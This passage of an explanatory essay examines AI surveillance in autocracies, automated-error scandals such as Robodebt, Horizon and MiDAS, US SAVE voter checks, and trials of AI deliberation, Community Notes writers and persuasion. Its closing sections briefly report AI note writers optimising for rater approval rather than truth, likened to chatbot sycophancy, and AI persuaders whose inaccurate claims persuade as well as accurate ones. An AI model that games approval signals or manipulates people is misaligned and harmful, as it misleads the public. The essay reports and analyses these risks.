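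They also argue that accuracy will not last, because people adapt. Opponents learn which words and movements attract attention, then use code or leave their phones at home. Yang's finding that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased supports part of this argument. But an organiser who avoids phones and public posts will find it harder to recruit strangers, so the government may benefit even when it fails to identify him.

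### Whether rulers mind punishing innocent people

How much false positives matter to a ruler depends on how much they harm him. In the example with one test, punishing everyone on the list means punishing 101 innocent people for each real threat. A ruler who cares only about staying in power would do this if missing a threat harmed him more than 101 times as much as punishing an innocent person. If he believes one organiser could start a revolution, he might well accept that ratio. With two independent tests, the ratio falls to about one to one.

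Police can also use milder measures than punishment, such as visiting the people on the list, stopping them from travelling before an anniversary or watching them. In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in a country of roughly 16 million, or more than 5,000 for every million inhabitants. At that ratio, a list of 10,098 people in a population of one million would give each employee about two suspects. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false alarms to overwhelm security services, but a state willing to spend that much on surveillance could investigate everyone on the list.

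Punishing innocent people still has drawbacks for a ruler. If the obedient suffer as often as the disobedient, people have less reason to obey. Xu cites evidence that indiscriminate repression can provoke a backlash and damage the economy, and argues that stable dictatorships therefore rarely use it on a large scale. Such repression can also deprive a ruler of accurate information, as when officials in heavily purged Chinese counties exaggerated their harvests.

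Mistakes might also make people more afraid. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they overestimate how much the state sees. They expect the bluff to fail once people notice the system's mistakes. This seems likely when the mistake is absurd, but a wrongful arrest may frighten the neighbours more than it reassures them. Neither Xu nor Beraja measured which reaction is more common.

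### Health codes and the end of zero-COVID

China's health codes are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example. During the pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could bar someone from public places or confine them to their home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or any workable way to appeal. Where officials had to prevent every outbreak, they had good reason to prefer a low threshold for red codes, because their superiors would blame them for a missed infection but not for a healthy person stuck at home.

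In 2022, depositors tried to travel to Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to protest after several rural banks in the province froze their savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them. The city's disciplinary inspectors later confirmed this. They found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and they punished five officials.

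This was a serious abuse, but it is a poor illustration of the calibration dilemma, because officials knew whom they wanted to stop and overrode the system by hand. No program had misjudged the depositors' risk of infection. The case shows how easily a government can repurpose a tool once everyone has to carry it.

The red codes did not stop the protests for long. In July, about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes attacked them. The authorities soon began to repay some of the money, but only after both the codes and the violence had failed to make the depositors give up.

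Anastasopoulos and Lian see the end of China's zero-COVID policy as the clearest case of "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens control until people resist and then abruptly loosens it. The government lifted most of its restrictions on December 7, 2022, soon after the blank-placard protests spread to several cities.

The protests probably hastened the decision, but the government also had other reasons to make it. It had already relaxed some rules on November 11, before the largest protests. Omicron was spreading faster than lockdowns could contain it, and Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention economic and administrative strain. The codes measured exposure to a virus, not disloyalty, so the reversal is not evidence that China had set a political risk score badly.

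The protests showed that surveillance could not prevent a movement without central organisers. Carrozza and colleagues describe how anger over the lockdowns grew for months despite heavy censorship, and people who met on the street needed no leader whom the police could have arrested in advance. But the government remained in power. It dropped the lockdown policy, detained or pressured some of the protesters, and suppressed public discussion of what had happened. In Popper's terms, people had forced the government to correct a decision but were no closer to being able to replace it.

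### Iran's cameras

In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iran's morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. Months of protest followed. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the government responded by installing AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it.

Control failed here, though the system may have identified offenders accurately. Even if cameras correctly identify 100,000 women without headscarves, the state still has 100,000 people to punish. Anastasopoulos and Lian's calculation depends on offenders being rare. When offenders are common, false positives matter less, and the problem is that the state can't or doesn't dare to punish every offender.

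Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of Iranians protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026, and that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias. They say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, a figure that is very hard to verify. On their account, surveillance neither prevented the uprising nor saved the government, which survived because armed men obeyed orders to shoot. Whether machines could one day replace those men is a central question in arguments about permanent dictatorship.

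Surveillance may still have been useful after the protests ended, because recordings can help police find people they couldn't arrest at the time. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention Nikolay Glukhin, whom Moscow's facial-recognition system identified after he protested alone in the metro in 2019. They treat his case as an example of resistance because he won a ruling at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but it also shows that a state could find one peaceful protester in a city of more than 12 million. By the time of the ruling, Russia had left the human rights convention that the court enforces.

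### Countries that buy surveillance ready-made

China's surveillance also depends on people. Carrozza and colleagues note that neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations have long watched everyday life. They doubt that AI has given established dictatorships like China's total control. They see a greater risk in partly democratic countries, where a government can now buy facial recognition and a "safe city" platform as a package without first building a network of watchers like China's.

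This forecast is plausible but untested. A package might have much less effect in a country where officials don't visit the people it flags, just as cameras without facial recognition made no measurable difference in China. But opponents in a country with elections are often easier to identify, because they join parties, sign petitions and speak in public.

Venezuela gives some idea of how much harm a government can do with such information. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had signed petitions to remove him from office, and distributed them to public offices in an easily searchable program. The signatures identified his opponents, so the government did not need AI to predict who they were. Xu cites a study that found that after the list came out, listed voters' earnings fell by 5 percent and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

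## Cases of automated error in democratic governments

Public bodies in Australia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the US state of Michigan used automated systems to accuse thousands of innocent people. Some kept doing so for many years, even though courts, newspapers and opposition parties in these democracies were free to object. Official inquiries and courts have since established much of what happened, including who knew about the errors and when.

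### Robodebt

Australia pays most working-age benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the earnings people had reported with yearly figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person could not supply old payslips, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

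Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Her employer and the tax office correctly recorded her income for the year as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and bill her for an overpayment.

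Officials also overestimated how much debt there was to collect. According to excerpts that Self-Employed Australia published from the official inquiry, they seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant a large pool of unpaid debt. But a mismatch did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had probably already found most of the real overpayments by reviewing about 20,000 files for each year. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

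In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the law journal LSJ reports that there is no evidence anyone passed this advice on at the time to the department designing the scheme. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal had ruled against averaging in numerous cases. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal does not publish rulings at that level, so each ruling cancelled only one person's debt.

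The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it faced a Federal Court challenge from Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid. The court then found her debt unlawful. A class action settlement in 2020 returned more than A$751 million and added A$112 million in compensation.

Finding out who had known took longer, and happened only after voters replaced the government in 2022 and the new government set up the Royal Commission. In the preface to the commission's report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that she also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, so at least one watchdog that should have caught the error had also failed.

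### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents have to justify it afterwards. After a benefit fraud by an organised gang became a political scandal in 2013, the authority pursued fraud much more aggressively. It investigated childcare agencies and treated whole groups of their customers as suspects. It also applied the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €9,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to return the full €9,000.

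A risk model trained on past cases helped choose which applications staff would check. It gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. Staff who received a high-scoring file did not learn the reason for its score.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had treated a group of about 300 families unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman called for compensation that August, also with little effect. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It changed its position only after a lawyer for the parents, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament had exposed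 the affair.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister's party came first in the election, and he stayed in office.

### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. The program compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire when the two differed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking. If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the program could issue a finding of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed sum, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also sometimes spread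 a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, much the same mistake as Robodebt's.

The agency later reviewed its findings up to August 2015. Of 40,195 fraud findings the program made by itself, 85 percent were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates doesn't exactly measure their effect. But a 44 percent error rate is still very high, and it is a good reason to doubt that involving a person somewhere in the process is enough to prevent such errors.

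Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015. The agency ended fully automated findings that August but left the earlier ones in place until a settlement in early 2017 required it to review them. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that the victims could also seek damages.

### Horizon

From 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office installed Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, in its branches. The software sometimes wrongly showed that money was missing. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, had to make up such shortfalls under their contracts. The Post Office dismissed many who couldn't pay, and it brought hundreds of prosecutions itself for theft, fraud or false accounting.

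A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams estimated in 2025 that about 1,000 people had been convicted on Horizon evidence and that about 10,000 were eligible for redress. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

Tests of the Post Office's Horizon system found accounting errors in 1999, before the national roll-out. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The people whom the engineer had helped to convict did not see this advice until 2020. By then 555 sub-postmasters had won a civil case, in which the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs could have caused the shortfalls in their accounts and that for years Horizon had not been remotely reliable. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024, a few months after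 a television drama made the scandal famous.

### How long correction took

The table shows the time from the earliest clear warning on record to the ruling, settlement or court challenge that forced the institution to give up its position.

| | What the system did | People harmed | First clear warning | What forced correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Averaged yearly income to create debts | About 433,000 | November 2014, legal advice | Federal Court challenge, November 2019 | 5 years |
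| **Dutch childcare benefits** | Scored parents for risk; officials reclaimed whole years of benefit | Roughly 40,000 recognised parents | March 2017, internal legal memo | Press, members of parliament and a court reversal, October 2019 | 2 years 7 months |
| **MiDAS** | Issued fraud findings and penalties | About 40,000 | April 2015, federal lawsuit | Settlement of that lawsuit, early 2017 | Just under 2 years |
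| **Horizon** | Showed shortfalls that did not exist | About 1,000 convicted; about 10,000 eligible for redress | 1999, tests before roll-out | Ruling for 555 sub-postmasters, December 2019 | 20 years |

These times depend on which warnings are still on record. A lawyer had been complaining on behalf of Dutch parents since 2014, and counting from then would make the delay about five years. MiDAS claimants must have complained to the agency well before anyone sued. The ranking of the cases is therefore doubtful, but it is clear that correction took years and that outside pressure caused it every time.

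The sample is also biased in two directions. It omits errors that nobody exposed, some of which may have lasted longer than Horizon's. A scheme that wrongly bills 300 people, for example, may never attract a class action. It also omits programs that worked well, or whose faults staff fixed within a week, because these don't lead to royal commissions. So these cases can't show that software makes more mistakes than caseworkers do. They are much better evidence of why a mistake can last once an institution has committed to it.

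### Why the errors lasted

All four institutions made the accused disprove the accusation. Australians needed payslips that were sometimes years old, Dutch parents needed complete records, and in Michigan silence could count as guilt. In Britain, a change in the law made disproving an accusation harder. Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed this rule, courts presumed a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could hardly find such evidence, because it was in Fujitsu's records.

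The burden of proof also limits how many accusations an institution can make. When Australian investigators had to gather evidence for each debt, they reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Once recipients had to gather the evidence instead, each additional accusation took the department little work, and it could send out hundreds of thousands.

Staff who might have noticed that a debt was absurd had little power to stop it. MiDAS issued many findings without them, and Dutch officials thought the law gave them no room to ask for €200 when the rule required €9,000. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the institutions had removed a reviewer who could have blocked bad accusations. The Michigan figures suggest that restoring the reviewer helps only if that person has the time, information and authority to disagree with the program's findings.

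Complaints reached all four institutions, but as separate cases. Suppose a department wrongly bills 100,000 people and 2 percent of them appeal. Two hundred tribunal members hear ten cases each and cancel all 2,000 debts. The department's records now show an error rate of 2 percent, although every bill was wrong. If staff had checked 100 bills at random, they would have found 100 errors. Sub-postmasters had a similar problem, because Post Office helpline staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

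The internal legal warnings did identify a pattern, but managers did not act on them. Holmes attributed this partly to how far Australian public servants would go to please ministers who wanted savings. Prendergast's model predicts such behaviour even where nobody fears arrest. An official who told a minister that Robodebt was illegal would have removed the savings from the minister's budget, while the people with false debts had no influence over the official's career.

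### Merging data in the United States

On March 20, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order against "information silos". The order required federal agencies to share unclassified records with one another and to get access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and duplicate payments. That aim is sensible, but the danger is that a record accurate enough for its original purpose may not be accurate enough for a new one.

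Five days later, Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give election officials a way to check voters' citizenship. The department adapted Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which Congress had created in 1986 to check the immigration status of people who applied for benefits. According to a federal appeals court's order in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2026), SAVE had searched mainly immigration records, one person at a time, and ordinarily couldn't confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States. The new version accepts Social Security numbers and searches for many people at once.

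A state now uploads its voters' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Homeland Security sends them to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether they match its records and whether those records list the person as a citizen. According to the Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), if the check doesn't confirm citizenship and an immigration number is available, the SAVE system searches 16 more databases. An analyst reviews any case that is still unresolved. If the analyst can't resolve it, SAVE prompts the state to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

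None of this requires machine learning. The errors come from Social Security records, which may still list someone as a noncitizen years after she became a citizen. An outdated entry makes little difference to her pension, but it can cause her to lose her voter registration.

### What SAVE got wrong

By June 2026, at least 25 states had checked at least 67 million voter registrations, according to WPXI's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship*. One of the people flagged was Anthony Nel, a Texan who was born in South Africa and had been a US citizen for more than a decade. He had 30 days to prove his citizenship, but his passport had expired. By the time he had renewed it, the county had cancelled his registration, which he later got back.

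Latina Lista's *Since When Is Registering to Vote a Red Flag?* (2026) cites figures from an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. In Nel's county, 12 of the 84 flagged voters (14 percent) proved they were citizens. In all the Texas counties that replied, the share was more than 5 percent. These are minimum figures, because a citizen who ignores the letter remains on the list of suspects.

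In seven states with about 35 million registered voters, SAVE flagged about 4,200 people. If between 5 and 14 percent of them were citizens, that would be roughly 210 to 600 people. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag very few of the voters it checks, but a flag would still be poor evidence against any one person. The true number of wrongly flagged citizens is unknown, partly because some states don't publish it. Florida's secretary of state did not tell PolitiFact the number for that state.

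States treated flagged voters very differently. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026) reports that Utah sent letters to thousands of voters, then sent ballots listing only federal races to more than 4,000 who hadn't replied. As in Michigan, not replying counted against voters. Many who got letters were older people who had not needed citizenship documents when they registered. North Carolina sent letters to nearly 1,400 voters two days before early voting began, but its election board has since confirmed that citizens can vote while it resolves the queries.

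The Justice Department also drew up its own lists from state voter rolls and federal databases. In October 2026 it demanded that California set aside the ballots of 20,930 people it suspected of being noncitizens. Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026) reports that UCLA researchers could not find 8,880 of them on the current voter roll and that at least 22 appeared to be citizens. The missing names suggest that the list was out of date, but they don't show that those people were citizens. The researchers also did their analysis for a group suing the government. Outlook India's *Trump Noncitizen Voter Lists* (2026) notes that in earlier checks of similar lists, Nevada found no noncitizen voters among 1,500 suspects, and a review in Maricopa County, Arizona, reduced 207 possible cases to eight.

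### What the courts and states corrected

On June 22, 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the new version of SAVE unlawful. According to Votebeat's *Judge blocks feds from using immigration database to check voter eligibility* (2026), she wrote that officials had combined citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable". The government switched off the new features, but a court in Florida ordered it to restore some of them for four states under an earlier settlement. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Sooknanan's ruling.

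In September the Supreme Court suspended it, by six votes to three, until the appeal is over. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*, the majority thought that the challengers' claims "likely lack merit" and that the government has a duty to answer states that ask about a voter's citizenship. The effect on the November midterm elections was probably small, because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of an election. This rule leaves time to correct errors before they can keep people from voting, though it does not require anyone to find them.

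In October Sooknanan struck down the Justice Department's own collection of voter rolls, calling it an attempt "to decide who gets to vote", as Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) reports. The department has appealed. In WHYY's *Judge rejects feds' attempt to obtain Delaware's private voting data*, a lawyer who opposed the department in Delaware said that all 28 federal district courts with active cases had rejected its demands for state data.

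California officials refused to set the ballots aside, and a district judge, an appeals court and the Supreme Court all declined to order them to. The Justice Department dropped the case after the election because, it said, officials would soon have mixed the disputed ballots with the others (Homeland Security News Wire, *Trump's DOJ Ends California Suit Over Suspected Noncitizen Voters After Midterm Losses*). However, *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that the department did not withdraw the grand jury subpoenas it had sent to several counties. Officials who expect a criminal investigation may find it harder to refuse next time.

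Because states run American elections, the Department of Homeland Security could flag a voter, but only state or local officials could remove her from the rolls. This second step protects voters only where the state makes its own inquiries.

Unlike errors in a benefits file, errors in a voter roll can also do harm by affecting who can vote to replace the government. In this case the correction came in time for the election, in which the president's party lost control of Congress.

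### The government's reply

The Justice Department argues that SAVE reports only whether the government can confirm someone's citizenship, never that the person is a noncitizen, and that states decide whether to cancel a voter's registration. The department also says the old version was slower and less reliable. Michael Morley, a law professor at Florida State University, told Votebeat that the June ruling kept the government from using its most accurate sources. That is a fair point, since a state that wants to check citizenship will use worse data if it can't get better data.

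The claim about responsibility describes the law accurately, but it would not have helped Nel. The federal government could tell him that Texas had cancelled his registration, Texas could say that the doubt about his citizenship came from the federal government, and he was left to resolve it. The government also maintains that even rare illegal votes matter, because each one cancels a citizen's vote. By the same reasoning, each citizen wrongly kept from voting matters just as much, so the comparison depends on the number of each. Outlook India cites a Reuters count of 129 noncitizens charged with illegal voting under federal law since 1996. Charges understate the true number, but it would have to be far higher to justify a tool that wrongly stops even a few hundred citizens from voting.

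### From fixed rules to current AI

Of the systems described here, only the Dutch risk model clearly learned from data. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, Horizon had bugs, and SAVE compares records. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often current AI would make mistakes. A language model that could read a claimant's payslips might well have avoided Robodebt's error by working out what she earned each fortnight.

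Better software would not remove the reasons these errors lasted. A department can put the burden of proof on claimants or ignore its lawyers whatever program it uses. Current AI might even make some errors harder to expose. Robodebt's flaw was a single rule that a tribunal member could check with a calculator, and a court that rejected it in one case in effect rejected it in all of them. A model that learned from data may go wrong in a different way for each claimant, leaving no common rule for a court to strike down. A language model can also write a fluent reason for every refusal, whether or not that reason produced the decision.

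In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, live facial recognition in Britain and a police platform in China. They found that the same features enabled authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations, where they had expected the features to differ greatly. These features included the reuse of administrative data for policing and human checks that staff did not carry out properly. Centralised systems often escaped formal oversight because security agencies ran them. In fragmented systems, responsibility was spread over so many parties that nobody had to answer for the result, much as in Nel's case. The study covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed in English, so it can't show how common these problems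 are.

In one of the six cases, the error was corrected early. Amsterdam built a model called Slimme Check ("Smart Check") to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, adjusted it and then ran it on real applications for a few months in 2023. In this pilot, the model showed new biases, this time against women and Dutch nationals, and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation, so the city abandoned it. Officials had decided in advance what to measure, and they could still stop without refunding anyone or admitting to years of unlawful decisions.

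## Trials of AI tools that help people find and fix errors

Each victim of Robodebt or Horizon saw only their own wrong bill or false shortfall, and it took years for anyone to connect the cases. Optimists such as Goldfarb expect AI to spread capability widely. If they are right, AI should help such victims compare what they know, agree on what has gone wrong and tell others. Researchers have tested several such tools on thousands of people. Most trials measured how users responded, not whether any institution changed a decision.

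### A machine that drafts common ground

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements a divided group can endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

In a typical session, five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions in a simulated election to pick the best ones. The five people then rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, which the group then ranks.

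The election rule stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five people favour the same compromise, and the system drafts it in three slightly different wordings. If each person voted for one favourite, each wording might get one vote and lose to a draft that only two people like. Under the Habermas Machine's rule, the extra wordings don't change the result.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The comparison covered only first drafts because the human mediators could not revise theirs. The machine's statements were longer, but participants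 still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

Groups that used the machine became less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. However, opinions converged similarly when a human mediator wrote the preferred statement, so the effect may come from mediation in general.

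The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average. By the researchers' measure, their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones, after they had criticised the first.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Citizens' assemblies normally begin by hearing from experts and establishing facts, but this one skipped that stage, and the machine does not check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that crime had doubled, it could include that error in a statement they would all endorse. If one member knew the true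 figure, she could put it in her criticism, and the revised statement might include it. But the trial measured agreement, so it is weak evidence that the machine helps people find errors.

Later writing has been cautious. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* says there is relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the trial's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. Tessler and colleagues concede that people who write privately to a machine lose the chance to get to know one another.

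### How Community Notes chooses a correction

Community Notes lets volunteers add corrections to posts on X (formerly Twitter). Some volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, and others rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that the algorithm learns each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. In practice, this viewpoint closely matches whether the rater is on the political left or right. In simplified form, the algorithm predicts the rating that person u will give note n as

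rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously the person usually rates, fᵤ is the person's viewpoint, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. The note's own score, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint cannot explain.

Suppose left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the first two terms are zero. If ninety left-wing raters find a note helpful and ten right-wing raters do not, the note has 90 percent support. The algorithm attributes half of each left-wing rating to viewpoint, so the note scores 0.5. A note that 70 percent of each side finds helpful scores 0.7 and ranks higher, despite having less support.

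This method benefits from the raters' differences, because people on opposite sides of politics probably make different mistakes on political questions. But the algorithm can't catch an error that both sides share, and a true note stays hidden if one side rejects it.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies that found the notes effective. Miller and colleagues work on the programme at SpaceXAI, but other researchers did most of the studies they cite. Researchers in one study judged 97 percent of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Another study found that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. A third found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

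The main weakness is delay. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that notes that got a verdict typically waited about six hours for it, and one in ten waited about 45 hours or more. Before that, someone has to notice the post and write the note. If a false post gets 80 percent of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46 percent reduces the total by only about 9 percent. Most notes never appear, and nearly 80 percent of human-written notes still lacked enough ratings or enough support from both sides.

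### Letting AI write the notes

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025. Any developer can now enter an AI program, which must pass automatic checks on its 50 latest notes before volunteers see its work. X then lets it submit more notes a day, up to 500, if raters like them.

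In R Street Institute's data, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of notes by people. This comparison favours AI, because the AI accounts choose from posts that users have already questioned, while people can write notes on any post.

Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. X showed 18 percent of the human notes and 13 percent of the AI ones. The AI writer had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it, so the human notes were usually written first and collected about twice as many ratings. The algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, so Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against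 0.18. In the full set of ratings, the AI notes' advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrist raters and smaller among right-wing ones.

The volume of AI notes has since grown quickly. Miller and colleagues report that X was showing 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. In June 2026 SpaceXAI's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 52 percent of the notes that X showed while using only 22 percent of volunteers' ratings, partly because it deletes its notes when early ratings are poor. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60 percent of the time, which should shorten the delay.

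All three studies measured whether raters approved of AI notes, not whether the notes were true. SpaceXAI trains the Community Writer on what raters have found helpful. If raters mostly reward a neutral tone and a respectable source, the program will learn to provide both, whether or not the source supports the claim. Chatbots become sycophantic in much the same way. Requiring agreement across the political divide reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a convincing error can fool both sides. A new accuracy study, like the one on vaccine notes, would be the best way to measure this risk.

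AI writers also correct posts that need no correction. Raters who rejected an AI note said in about half of cases that the post did not need one, which was their most common reason. One program accurately explained the origin of a character in a meme but missed that the post was a joke. R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes that they judged unnecessary.

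The programs depend on other institutions for facts. The sources they cite most include Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes, and they cite American statistical agencies more often than human writers do. If a government inflated its growth figures, as Martinez found autocracies do, a program might use them to "correct" a true post.

A few AI programs now write many of X's Community Notes. Early in the rollout, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. This creates the usual danger of algorithmic monoculture, because a kind of falsehood that the leading program misses may go uncorrected across the platform.

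People can still fill such gaps. In June 2026, only people had proposed notes on 30 percent of the posts with a visible note. Indicator also reported that the number of people who write at least one note a month fell by 8.4 percent. AI may not be the cause, because the community was already shrinking in 2025, and R Street Institute found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable as AI output grew.

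### Changing people's minds

Every reader sees the same Community Note, but a chatbot can respond to each person's own reasons for believing something. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), a language model argued with people against a conspiracy theory they believed. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, report that three rounds of conversation reduced belief in such theories by up to 20 percent, and that the effect could last two months. With a 20 percent reduction, someone who rated her belief at 80 out of 100 would drop to 64, so she would still lean towards the theory. This is a good result, because many people assume that no argument can shift such beliefs.

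The model argued for the truth because the researchers told it to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that other researchers have used chatbots to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared the persuasive ability of AI and skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

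| Who did the persuading | Average shift, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary people** | 4.7 points |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 points |
| **Best performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 points |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 points |
| **Elite debaters after practising against the AI** | 9.7 points |
| **AI** | About 13 points |

In a separate experiment, AI and canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an average of 6.6 pence more per person, and AI raised 21.3 pence more.

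The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive.

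Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was also nearly unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. These results weaken the hope that truth will win once both sides have the same AI, because a dishonest campaigner can use the same accurate claims as an honest one and invent more.

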